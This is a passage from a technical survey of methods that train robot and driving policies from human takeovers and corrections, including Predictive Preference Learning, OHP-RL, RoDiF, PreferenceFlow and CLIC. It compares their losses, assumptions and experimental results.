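plus the average of −ln π(a_h|s) over the states in which the person drove. Here s̃ is either the current state or a predicted one, and β is 0.1. The first term is the logistic loss on log-probabilities that Dual-Feedback Actor uses, and the second is behaviour cloning. PPL has no critic and no temporal-difference loss.

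The logistic loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared actions, so a policy can have a low loss while giving most of its probability to a third, bad action. This may be why PPL without the cloning term succeeded in only 4 percent of drives.

### How far ahead a preference holds

Suppose the road bends left and then right. The agent proposes going straight, and the person takes over and steers 10 degrees left. PPL predicts the states the car would pass through if it went straight, and copies the preference for 10 degrees left over straight to each of them:

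| State | Road | Best angle | Is 10 degrees left better than straight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and predicted states 1 to 2 | bends left | 10 degrees left | yes |
| Predicted states 3 to 5 | bends left, car near the edge | 15 degrees left | yes |
| Predicted states 6 to 10 | bends right | 5 degrees right | no |

With L = 4, all five comparisons are correct, but with L = 10, five of the 11 comparisons are wrong and train the policy to steer left at a right-hand bend.

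In predicted states 3 to 5, the comparison is still correct even though 10 degrees is no longer the best angle. Behaviour cloning would train the policy to output exactly 10 degrees there, which is too little. An experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which a program did the labelling, supports this advantage of comparisons. The full method succeeded in 81 percent of drives. Cloning the copied actions instead of comparing them reduced this to 36 percent, below the 42 percent reached without the predicted states.

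PPL therefore assumes that a preference between two actions carries over to nearby states, whereas the three smoothness assumptions concern nearby actions in the same state. For example, if a parked car makes both left and right better than straight, value doesn't fall steadily with distance from the best angle, but the preference for left over straight can still hold as the agent gets closer. On the winding road, value may change smoothly with the steering angle in every state, but the copied preference still becomes wrong when the road turns.

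### Three sources of error

Cai and colleagues bound how much worse the trained policy can be than the person's policy. The bound depends on three errors:

- δ_dist is the difference between the states that the trained policy visits and the states in the comparisons.
- δ_pref is the difference between the copied pairs of actions and the pairs that the person and the agent would really produce in those states.
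- ε is the amount by which the trained policy's logistic loss exceeds that of the person's policy on the same comparisons.

The first two are total variation distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The gap in expected total reward is at most

U/(1 − γ) × {√([ε + 4(βM + ln 2)δ_pref]/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist}

where U is the largest action gap under the person's policy, and M limits how far the log-probabilities of two actions can differ in the same state. A larger L should reduce δ_dist, because the comparisons cover more of the states that the agent would reach, but it increases δ_pref. The best L balances the two. In MetaDrive, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

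The bound explains this tradeoff but gives little information about how well a particular agent will drive. The gap can never exceed U/(1 − γ), and with β = 0.1, the bound is larger than that once δ_pref exceeds about 0.07. When states and actions are continuous, a finite set of comparisons has almost no overlap with a continuous distribution, so both distances are close to 1 however good the labels are. δ_pref also includes harmless differences. In predicted states 3 to 5 of the example, the person would steer 15 degrees instead of 10, which adds to δ_pref although the comparison is correct.

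### PPL with people and with programs

Five people trained agents in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps with each method. Training with PPL took 12 minutes:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

The people themselves succeeded in 95 percent of drives. PVP's 46 percent success rate is much lower than in its own experiments, where it trained for four times as many steps, so PPL's advantage here is mainly that it learns faster. Part of that advantage may come from showing people the path on the screen rather than from the new loss. Cai and colleagues tested the parts of PPL separately only with a program in place of people, and the program doesn't need a display to predict a crash.

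In the other experiments, neural networks trained for 20 million steps replaced the people. Two of the tasks came from Robosuite, a simulator of robot arms. In one, the arm wiped marks off a board, and in the other it placed a metal ring over a peg:

| Task | Expert's own success | PVP | PPL | Expert steps, PVP | Expert steps, PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 83% | 56% | 80% | 2,500 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 6,000 |
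| Table wiping | 84% | 58% | 80% | 2,300 of 4,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Nut assembly | 60% | 35% | 51% | 49,000 of 200,000 | 48,000 of 200,000 |

PPL performed close to the expert's level in MetaDrive and table wiping, with much less help than PVP needed. In nut assembly, it needed about as much help as PVP but succeeded more often.

These experts satisfy PPL's assumptions better than people do. In MetaDrive, the program took over exactly when the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow, so it never reacted late. On the robot-arm tasks, it took over when the predicted reward fell below a threshold, which gave the agent indirect information about a reward it was supposed to learn without.

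PPL doesn't need very accurate predictions. Replacing the simulator's predictions with a simple model of the car's motion, which treated all other traffic as stationary, reduced the success rate in MetaDrive only from 81 to 78 percent. With random errors of up to a quarter the size of the predicted state, PPL still beat the other methods in MetaDrive and table wiping. In nut assembly, it did so only with errors of up to an eighth.

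## Takeovers on robot arms: OHP-RL and the quality of human actions

PVP and Predictive Preference Learning train without a reward, so nothing in their data can contradict the person who takes over. Robot arms in a laboratory often have a reward, such as 1 when a camera image shows that the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A critic trained on this reward may assign a higher value to the robot's action than to the person's. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that reduces the person's influence when this happens.

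### Which actions the critic learns from

OHP-RL keeps two replay buffers. The online buffer holds steps where the robot acted by itself. The preference buffer holds the takeover steps, each with the person's action a_h, the action a_n that the policy proposed in the same state, the reward and the next state. Before training, the researchers put successful demonstrations in the preference buffer and some nearly random robot movements in the online buffer. Each update samples equally from both buffers.

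SAC trains the critic and actor on these steps, using a_h but not a_n, because the robot never carried out a_n and its outcome is unknown. Suppose the robot is about to hit a bell from the side, but the person takes over and presses it from above, earning the reward of 1. Storing a_n with that outcome would teach the critic that hitting the bell from the side works. PVP gives the rejected action a fixed value of −1, but that makes little sense when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

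OHP-RL uses a_n only in an additional loss for the actor:

g(s) × [‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖]

Here a is an action sampled from the current policy, ‖a − a_h‖ is its distance from the person's action, and g(s) is a *gate* between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the loss in each state. Suppose only sideways movement matters, the robot proposed moving 4 mm left, and the person moved 1 mm right. Before multiplying by the gate, the loss is:

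| Policy's action | Distance from a_h | Distance from a_n | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm left | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 mm left | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 mm left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 mm right | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 mm right | 2 | 7 | −5 |

The loss pushes the policy from the rejected action to the person's action and then stops, so the critic alone determines whether 3 mm right is better than 1 mm right. In Backseat Driver, the push away from a bad action grew with distance and could drive the policy to the edge of its range. This loss can't do that, because it never falls below minus the distance between the two actions. But it still depends on the preferred-side assumption, so if the best action is 6 mm left, on the far side of the rejected one, the loss pushes the policy the wrong way.

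### When guidance gives way to the critic

The gate is a small network with two training targets. In takeover states, its target is

σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and a is again sampled from the current policy. The stored a_n would be a poor choice here, since the policy may have stopped proposing it long ago. In states from the online buffer, where the robot acted alone, the target is 0.

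If the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to the person's action and 0.4 to the policy's, the target is 0.62. If the policy has improved and the values are 0.6 and 0.8, the target is 0.45. Success is worth at most 1, so, leaving aside SAC's bonus for randomness, the two values differ by at most 1 and the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The critic's comparison can therefore weaken the person's guidance but not remove it.

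The target of 0 can reduce the gate further. If a state makes up the same share of both buffers and its takeover target is 0.5, the best compromise between the two targets is 0.25. If its share of the online buffer is three times as large, the compromise is 0.125. Guidance therefore fades in states that the robot now passes through without a takeover.

An experiment on the bell task suggests that this fading matters more than the critic's comparison. The robot succeeded in 76 percent of trials with the gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere, and in all of them with a learned gate whose takeover target was always 0.5. The full method, which adds the critic's comparison, also succeeded in every trial and reduced the average time from 3.05 to 2.44 seconds. But this was the easiest of the three tasks, and the critic may matter more on the others.

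### Results on a real arm

People supervised a Franka robot arm and took over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that they could push and twist in any direction. The robot had to press a bell without tipping it over, push a ball, and move a sandbag that changed shape as the gripper held it. These are the success rates without human help after training:

| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
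| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Adapted PVP | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HIL-SERL puts the person's actions in its replay buffer but ignores the actions the person rejected. SILRI also keeps the policy close to a network that imitates the person. HACO, a predecessor of PVP, uses no reward, and its failure here suggests that takeovers alone were not enough. OHP-RL itself succeeded in only 34 percent of bell trials without the SAC actor loss. The adapted PVP uses the reward and sets a fixed value of 0.1 only at the first step of each takeover, so its results are weak evidence of how well the original PVP would do.

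Mo and colleagues don't report how many people supervised the robot. They show takeover rates only as curves, which fall during training for OHP-RL.

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and SILRI did about equally well. When each takeover only moved the arm to a safe region instead of towards the goal, SILRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 percent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52 percent. Imitation teaches the robot to go to the safe region, while a comparison is correct as long as going there is better than what the robot was about to do.

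The opposite approach to disagreement can also work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, assume that the critic is wrong whenever it values the policy's action above the person's. Their method, PACT, first looks for a stretch before the takeover in which the robot was losing ground, using a network that learned from demonstrations to estimate progress. It then subtracts

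max(0, Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h))

from the temporal-difference targets in that stretch, with smaller deductions for earlier steps. This is the hinge loss with a margin of zero, used as a penalty on the actions that led to the takeover. If the critic values the robot's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, the last target in the stretch falls by 0.2. In the same situation, OHP-RL would weaken the person's guidance.

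PACT succeeded in an average of 82.5 percent of trials across five tasks on a real robot arm, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL. The share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. Much of the gain in success came from an assembly task, where the rate rose from 10 to 62.5 percent. Which approach is safer depends on how often the person's action is actually better.

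### How good are takeover actions?

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this in the study of eight people with remote control experience, who each supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The participants produced about 40,000 steps of human control. For each task, the researchers trained a separate reference policy and its Q-function, and used them to judge the participants' actions.

The only reward was for reaching the goal, so an action that leads to the goal in n steps has a Q-value of about γⁿ. A Q-value can therefore be converted into a number of steps. The *suboptimality* of an action is the number of steps to the goal after taking it, divided by the number after taking the reference policy's action. In both cases the reference policy acts from then on. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example:

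| Action | Q-value | Steps to the goal | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's | 0.82 | 20 | 1 |
| Person's | 0.55 | 60 | 3 |
| Robot's | 0.45 | 80 | 4 |

The person's action is far from optimal but still better than the robot's. Ranking it above the robot's action is therefore correct, but behaviour cloning would teach the robot an action that takes three times as long as necessary.

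Takeover actions had a mean suboptimality of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. The human action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. By this measure, the person's action was no better in 30 to 48 percent of corrections, whereas Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time implies that only 5 percent of answers are wrong.

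The researchers also measured progress over whole takeovers. If the robot is 40 steps from the goal at the start of a ten-step takeover and 35 at the end, it has moved five steps closer in ten steps, so the takeover scores 0.5. The reference policy would score about 1. In 83.0 percent of takeover segments the score was below 1, and in 30.1 percent it was negative, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal. Even these takeovers may have helped, if the robot would otherwise have dropped the object or moved still further away.

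These figures depend on the accuracy of the reference Q-function. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that people sometimes used a different strategy from the learned policy, such as grasping an object from the other side, and the Q-function may undervalue these unfamiliar actions. Small errors also have a large effect near the goal. A Q-value of 0.95 corresponds to about 5 steps from the goal and 0.90 to about 10.5, so an error of 0.05 can double the suboptimality. A single action lasts a fraction of a second, so it should rarely triple the remaining time unless the robot is near the goal or the action causes a serious setback. The average of 3.16 may therefore partly reflect errors in the Q-function. The participants also had to judge depth from two camera views on a screen, which probably made them clumsier than someone standing next to the robot.

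Their method, Q-OIL, makes weaker assumptions about takeovers. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each takeover step, which encourages the robot to explore what the person did. The actor learns from a critic that includes this bonus, but that critic takes its estimate of the next state's value from a second critic, which learns only from the task reward. The bonus therefore can't spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover, as the value of a person's actions can in PVP. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of trials, while reinforcement learning combined with behaviour cloning never succeeded.

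The study also matters for research with simulated labellers. A program that took over when the robot's recent progress stalled gave the same ranking of six learning methods as real people did. A program that took over when the robot's current action was bad, a common choice in earlier work, gave a different ranking.

### Tolerating wrong comparisons

One response to wrong labels is to let the policy violate some of them. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, do this for diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. For each comparison i, let Δᵢ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, times a constant. The comparison then casts a vote σ(Δᵢ), which is near 1 if the policy satisfies it and near 0 if it doesn't. With N comparisons, the loss is approximately

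−ln σ(σ(Δ₁) + … + σ(Δ_N) − (1 − c)N)

where c is the largest share of labels that might be wrong. With 1,000 comparisons and c = 0.3, the policy needs about 700 votes. The loss is about 10 at 690 votes and almost zero at 710. It works like a margin loss on the whole set of labels, with a tolerance for 300 violations.

A comparison that the policy strongly violates also loses its influence. At Δᵢ = −4, the gradient of the ordinary logistic loss is at 98 percent of its maximum size, but the slope of the vote is only 0.018. The small slope helps when the label is wrong, but a policy that starts out strongly violating a correct label may never learn it.

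In a simulated task, a robot had to pass obstacles on the left, which it initially did in 20 percent of trials. RoDiF raised this to 88 percent with correct labels, 86 percent with 20 percent of the labels reversed, and 84 percent with 30 percent reversed. SimPO, which requires a fixed margin, reached 43, 9 and 21 percent in the same three cases. On a sorting task, RoDiF only raised the share of the preferred behaviour from 23 to 38 percent, even with correct labels.

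In these tests, a program rather than a person labelled whole trajectories by the type of behaviour and then reversed some labels at random. RoDiF also treats each step of a preferred trajectory as better than the matching step of the other, even though the robot may be in a different state in each. On the obstacle task, the researchers set c knowing how many labels they had reversed, and the method needed c to be at least about that large. With takeovers like those in the Q-OIL study, c might have to be close to 0.5. Consistent mistakes, such as those of a supervisor who always reacts late, could also outweigh correct labels.

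### Reweighting good and bad actions

Action Preference Optimization doesn't need two actions from the same state. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) label the person's actions as good and the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as bad. They apply this to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The loss for one action is

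−w₊σ(r − z) for a good action

−w₋σ(z − r) for a bad action

where r is how much the action's log-probability has risen since the start of training, and z measures how far the whole policy has changed. Training thus makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the overall change.

The weights correct for how these models represent movement. The models divide each movement into numbered steps and predict a step's number, so choosing a neighbouring step counts as a mistake even though the movement is almost the same. Action Preference Optimization therefore measures the distance between the model's movement and the recorded one. As this distance grows, the weight w₊ increases and w₋ decreases, so training concentrates on good actions that the model gets badly wrong and bad actions that it still copies.

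This weighting doesn't protect against wrong labels, and may increase their effect. If a person makes a clumsy movement that is nothing like the model's, that movement gets a large weight. Beck's variance weighting instead gave large corrections less weight. The ten steps before a takeover may also include good actions, and the ones that the model still produces get the most weight.

The average success rate still rose from 40.5 to 48 percent on four simulated tasks, using 50 trajectories with human takeovers for each task. Behaviour cloning on the same data brought no improvement. Training with the same kind of loss but without the new weights gave an average of 44.5 percent, and most of the difference between the two came from one task. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece over a stick, success rose from 65 to 85 percent in 20 trials.

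### Limiting the slope of the preference score

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged and trains a separate network to score its actions. The network learns the score F(s, a) from pairs of ten-step movements, each pairing the person's movement a_h with a movement a_n that the policy generates from the same starting state. The main loss is the logistic loss on F(s, a_h) − F(s, a_n). When the robot acts, the program shifts each planned movement slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest.

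The logistic loss alone can make that slope extremely steep. For each action in a pair, the researchers therefore add

max(0, ‖∇F(s, a)‖ − k)²

where ‖∇F(s, a)‖ is how fast the score changes with the action, and k is the cap. The penalty is zero until the slope exceeds k. This imposes the bounded-rate assumption on the preference score instead of the Q-value. If the cap is 0.5 per millimetre and also holds between the two actions, the scores of actions 1 mm apart can differ by at most 0.5. A wrong label on two nearly identical actions then does little damage, whereas PVP demands a gap of 2 for every pair. But the cap can't correct the direction of a wrong label. A second penalty keeps the slope near zero around actions from expert demonstrations, where the robot needs no help.

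People supplied 50 episodes with takeovers for each of four tasks, all inserting plugs such as USB and Ethernet connectors. Each episode contained only two to five seconds of human control. The success rate rose from 69 to 90.5 percent over 200 trials, compared with 84.5 percent for behaviour cloning on the takeovers. Without the cap, success fell to 15 percent at the same strength of guidance. Weaker guidance raised it only to 81 percent, so the cap does more than prevent overly large nudges.

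The experiments also give some evidence that the people's actions were better on these tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs, success fell to 63.5 percent, lower than with the unchanged policy. Comparisons may work particularly well for inserting a plug, because a small sideways correction is often enough and a person can easily see which way to move.

### Deciding which pairs to keep

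Many doubtful comparisons come from robot actions that the person never saw. PHIL, the system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows the operator the robot's planned movement in a headset, as a path drawn in the real workspace. Predictive Preference Learning also showed drivers a path, but PHIL uses the display to decide which pairs to keep as well.

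Every ten steps, or half a second, the policy plans the next 30 steps. It keeps doing this during a takeover, and the operator sees each new plan. Once a plan looks acceptable, the operator lets go. PHIL treats that last plan as accepted and doesn't use it as a rejected action. It pairs each earlier plan from the takeover with the 30 steps the robot carried out from the same state. If the recording ends before those 30 steps are complete, PHIL drops the pair.

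Suppose an operator takes over at step 100 and lets go after 35 steps. The policy makes plans at steps 100, 110, 120 and 130. PHIL drops the last plan and keeps three pairs. The preferred movement in the third pair runs from step 120 to step 149, so the policy carried out the second half of that movement. PHIL assumes that this half was good because the operator had approved the plan. It also assumes that the operator rejected the plan from step 120, although they may have needed another half second to react.

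The training loss is the logistic loss on the difference between the policy's imitation errors for the two movements, plus ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations. The researchers compared it with behaviour cloning on four real tasks, using five episodes with takeovers per task. Some takeovers were proactive, made with the headset before an expected error, and others were reactive, made without it. The average success rates were:

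| Takeovers | Behaviour cloning | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five reactive episodes | 37% | 31% |
| Three reactive, two proactive | 52% | 12% |
| Five proactive episodes | 40% | 54% |

The preference loss beat behaviour cloning only with proactive takeovers. The headset changed both the timing of the takeovers and whether the operator had seen the rejected plans, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The 12 percent for mixed data is harder to explain. Reactive takeovers often begin by backing away from an error, while proactive ones continue with the task, so the two may give conflicting comparisons in similar states. Each task had only 25 trials per condition, but the preference loss did worst with mixed data on all four tasks.

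The timing of the takeovers affected what the robots learned. In 120 successful trials, robots that had cloned reactive takeovers made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, compared with 21 for robots that had cloned proactive takeovers.

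## CLIC: each correction marks out a set of acceptable actions

Most of the losses for takeovers and corrections either rank one action above another or train the policy to copy the better one. In *Beyond Behavior Cloning*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) argue that a comparison gives too little information when actions are continuous, because it ranks two actions and doesn't rank the rest. Their method, Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections (CLIC), uses each correction to define a region of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from it. They revised the paper in 2026 as *From Action Labels to Sets*.

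CLIC is an imitation learning method that uses no reward and no temporal-difference loss. It is relevant here because it learns from off-policy data. It keeps all corrections in a buffer and continues to train on them after the policy that prompted them has changed.

### What one comparison leaves open

The objection is strongest for an *energy-based policy*, which CLIC uses in its main experiments. A network gives each action an energy E(s, a), and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−E(s, a)), so low energy means high probability. The policy can give high probability to two separate actions, such as passing a parked car on the left and passing it on the right. But it is so flexible that you can infer little about one action's energy from another's.

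Suppose the labeller prefers steering 6 degrees left to 2 degrees, and the car can choose only among three angles:

| Angle | Energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 3 | 4% |
| 6 degrees | 1 | 26% |
| 25 degrees | 0 | 71% |

The policy's log-probability for steering 6 degrees is 2 higher than for steering 2 degrees, so a hinge loss with a margin of 1 is zero. Further training on this comparison therefore doesn't change the policy, even though the policy usually steers 25 degrees.

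Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because raising the probability of 6 degrees lowers the probability of every other angle. But it treats 6 degrees as the only right answer, so if the labeller meant 7, a flexible network will learn the mistake exactly. CLIC's sets are a compromise between an ordering, which is too loose, and a single target, which is too strict.

### Why relative corrections go stale

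Suppose the best angle is 10 degrees left. The policy steers 2 degrees, the labeller signals "further left", and the program takes a fixed step of 4 degrees, which gives 6. Many updates later, the policy steers 9 degrees and the program draws the old correction from the buffer. It can use it in several ways:

| How the program reads the old correction | Effect on a policy at 9 degrees |
|---|---|
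| Copy 6 degrees | pulls it back towards 6 |
| Take another step left | pushes it to 13, past the best angle |
| Choose an angle closer to 6 than to 2 | none, since 9 already qualifies |

The correction was right when the labeller gave it, but under the first two readings it now makes the policy worse. *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (López Bosque, 2021) deals with such outdated corrections in a replay buffer. Deleting them would solve the problem but leave less data and let the policy forget what it learned in states it no longer visits.

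The last reading holds up better as the policy improves because 6 degrees only marks the edge of a region. The policy moves further inside the region, and the correction stops affecting it. However, this doesn't help if the correction was wrong from the start. If the policy had been at 9 degrees when the labeller signalled left, the step would have led to 13 and the region would have begun at 11, permanently excluding the best angle.

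### Half-spaces, polytopes and balls

Let a⁻ be the robot's action and a⁺ the labeller's. For a relative correction, a⁺ is the robot's action plus the fixed step. The simplest set is a *half-space*, all the actions at least as close to a⁺ as to a⁻:

H(a⁻, a⁺) = {a : ‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ ‖a − a⁻‖}

This is the preferred-side assumption with the boundary halfway between the two actions. It can exclude the best action when actions closer to that one aren't always better.

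A *polytope* is the overlap of several half-spaces:

P = H(a₁⁻, a₁⁺) ∩ H(a₂⁻, a₂⁺) ∩ … ∩ H(aₙ⁻, aₙ⁺)

One correction can produce several pairs. For example, a program can tilt the boundary a little to each side, which leaves a wedge of acceptable actions around the direction the labeller pointed and rules out actions far to either side.

A *ball* contains the actions within a certain distance of the labeller's:

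B(a⁻, a⁺) = {a : ‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ r‖a⁺ − a⁻‖}

where r lies between 0 and 1. If the person steers 6 degrees instead of 2 and r is 0.5, the ball runs from 4 to 8 degrees. At r = 0 only a⁺ is left, and CLIC turns into behaviour cloning. The ball is the same region as in Beck's written description of the directed margin loss. Because the radius depends on the size of the correction, the sets get smaller as the robot's actions approach the labeller's.

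The half-space suits relative corrections. The ball suits absolute corrections, where the labeller's action should itself be roughly right.

### Combining corrections

A single half-space still leaves many actions in the acceptable set. In the example with three angles, 25 degrees is in the same half-space as 6, so the set doesn't rule it out, and neither does the comparison. Unlike the comparison, the half-space does mark 3 degrees, 0 degrees and every angle to the right as unacceptable. Other corrections have to exclude the remaining unacceptable actions.

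Suppose a robot hand can move in two dimensions, x to the right and y upwards, both in centimetres. The best move in this state is (2.5, 2), and the labeller corrects the robot three times:

| Robot's move | Suggested move | Acceptable moves |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | x at least 1 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 2) | y at least 1 |
| (5, 4) | (4, 3) | x + y at most 8 |

The sets of actions allowed by the first two corrections overlap in a corner region that extends to the right and upwards without limit. The third correction cuts this region down to a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (7, 1) and (1, 7). The best move is inside the triangle, although the labeller never suggested it. Enclosing a region takes at least three half-spaces in two dimensions and at least 11 in ten dimensions, unless the limits on the robot's movement close it off sooner.

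A single correction is enough for a ball to enclose a region, and the overlap of several balls can cancel out a labeller's errors. Suppose the best move is (3.2, 1) and the labeller is imprecise. The robot first proposes (0, 0) and the labeller corrects it to (4, 0). Later the robot proposes (3, 5) and the labeller corrects it to (3, 2). With r = 0.5, the first ball has a radius of 2 and the second a radius of 1.5. They overlap in a narrow region that contains the best move but neither of the labeller's moves. A policy that outputs a single move and minimises the squared error would average the labeller's two moves and also land in this region. Behaviour cloning does not push an energy-based policy to average them, so the policy could learn a separate peak at each mistaken move.

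### From a set to a target for the policy

A policy shouldn't treat all the actions in a set as equally good, since 25 degrees and 6 degrees can be in the same half-space. CLIC therefore multiplies the current policy by a *soft membership function*, which is close to 1 well inside the set and close to 0 well outside it:

target(a) ∝ p(a is in the set) × π(a|s)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A logistic function such as

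σ([‖a − a⁻‖ − ‖a − a⁺‖]/T)

gives a half-space a soft edge, where a smaller T makes the edge sharper. On the boundary it equals 0.5. With T = 1 degree and the preference for 6 degrees over 2, one round of training works like this:

| Angle | Current policy | Membership | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 degrees | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 6 degrees | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
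| 10 degrees | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the policy, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It then computes a new target from the updated policy. If the policy matches each target exactly, the probability of the angle on the boundary rises in the first round, because 2 degrees loses nearly all its probability, then drops to 0.28 in the second and keeps falling. An angle of 6 degrees stays three times as likely as 10, because both are equally far inside the half-space and this correction gives no reason to favor either. A target computed without the current policy would make them equally likely, which would raise the probability of 10 degrees without evidence for it.

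The weighting also has a drawback. If the policy starts out giving most of its probability to 25 degrees, the target keeps most of the probability there. The robot then has to steer 25 degrees and be corrected again, so CLIC relies on a labeller who watches the robot act.

### When the sets close in on the best action

*Beyond Behavior Cloning* proves that the sets can converge to the best action, or to several equally good ones. With one best action and half-spaces, three conditions are enough:

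- Every set contains the best action.
- The labeller corrects the robot whenever its action is more than some tolerance away from the best one.
- The policy always chooses an action in the overlap of all the sets so far.

Each correction then removes the rejected action and every action less than half the correction's length away from it. If corrections are never shorter than 2 degrees, any two rejected angles must be at least 1 degree apart. A steering range of 60 degrees therefore fits at most 61 rejected angles, after which the labeller has nothing left to correct. In practice far fewer are enough, because each correction removes one whole side of the range.

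All three conditions are hard to meet exactly. If a correction step is more than twice as long as the robot's remaining error, the best action falls outside the half-space, so the labeller must use shorter steps or stop correcting before the robot is perfect. People also overlook mistakes, as in Wang and colleagues' study. The third condition assumes that the policy fits every set exactly, but a network only approximates them. The same state also rarely occurs twice, so in practice the overlap has to form from corrections in similar states.

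### The same idea for a Gaussian policy

A policy that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed width leads to a simpler loss. Let π(s) be the centre of the curve and v its variance. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an action is −‖a − π(s)‖²/(2v), so

ln π(a⁻|s) − ln π(a⁺|s) = [‖π(s) − a⁺‖² − ‖π(s) − a⁻‖²]/(2v)

The right-hand side is zero or negative exactly when the centre is at least as close to a⁺ as to a⁻, which means that it lies in the half-space. A loss that is zero inside the half-space and grows with the violation is therefore

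max(0, ln π(a⁻|s) − ln π(a⁺|s))

For a polytope, the program sums this loss over all the polytope's pairs, and the sum is zero only if the centre is in every half-space. If the labeller's own pair is the only one, the sum is the ordinary pairwise hinge loss on log-probabilities with a margin of zero. Replacing the hinge with a logistic curve gives the comparison term in Predictive Preference Learning.

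So the loss criticised as too weak is a special case of CLIC for Gaussian policies, where it works much better. Take the preference for 6 degrees over 2. If v = 1 and the centre starts at 2 degrees, the loss is 8. It falls by 4 for each degree that the centre moves left and reaches zero at 4 degrees, where it stops moving the centre. A Gaussian can satisfy the comparison only by moving its single peak, and nothing in the loss moves that peak to 25 degrees. An energy-based policy can have a peak at 25 degrees from the start, and the pairwise loss does not act on that peak.

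The loss would not correct a Gaussian that started at 25 degrees either, since 25 is closer to 6 than to 2. But the robot would then steer 25 degrees, and a single correction to the right would move the whole Gaussian.

### Simulated labellers

A program that knew a good action for each state stood in for the labeller in CLIC's simulated experiments. It gave accurate absolute corrections in some tests, added Gaussian noise to them in others, and in a third kind of test gave only a direction. CLIC had one variant with polytopes and one with balls. The average success rates over four robot tasks were:

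| Corrections | CLIC | Compared method |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95.4% and 97.4% | Proxy Value Propagation, 11% |
| With Gaussian noise | 90.6% and 93.3% | Diffusion Policy, 34.0% |
| Direction only | polytopes 93.3%, balls 0% | |

Proxy Value Propagation represents pairwise losses in this comparison. It succeeded in 44 percent of trials on one task and in none on the other three, an average of 11 percent, though the paper reports 6.6 percent. Several other reported averages also don't match the results for the individual tasks, so small differences between methods mean little, but these errors could not explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points.

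Diffusion Policy, which is trained by behaviour cloning, copied the noise in the labels, while CLIC had to match the labels only roughly.

### Why balls fail with relative corrections

For relative corrections, the program moved the robot's action by a step of 0.2 and gave the ball half that radius, 0.1. The ball therefore ends 0.3 away from the robot's action and excludes any better action further out. Suppose the best action is 0.6, the policy starts at 0, and each correction moves it by one full step:

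| Robot's action | Suggested action | Half-space | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | above 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | above 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | above 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

All three half-spaces contain 0.6, and each new one makes the earlier ones redundant. Only the last ball contains 0.6. No action is in all three balls, and the first two are still in the buffer, where they pull the policy back towards actions it has already moved away from. The problem of stale corrections returns because a small ball around a temporary suggestion is almost a target. Shrinking the step wouldn't help, since the balls would shrink with it and the chain of corrections would get longer.

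Partial corrections cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a person corrects the position of a robot's arm but says nothing about its hand, which is also wrong. The ball contains only actions whose hand command is close to the robot's mistaken one. The boundary of the half-space is perpendicular to the correction, so the half-space restricts the arm's command but not the hand's.

### Tests on real robots

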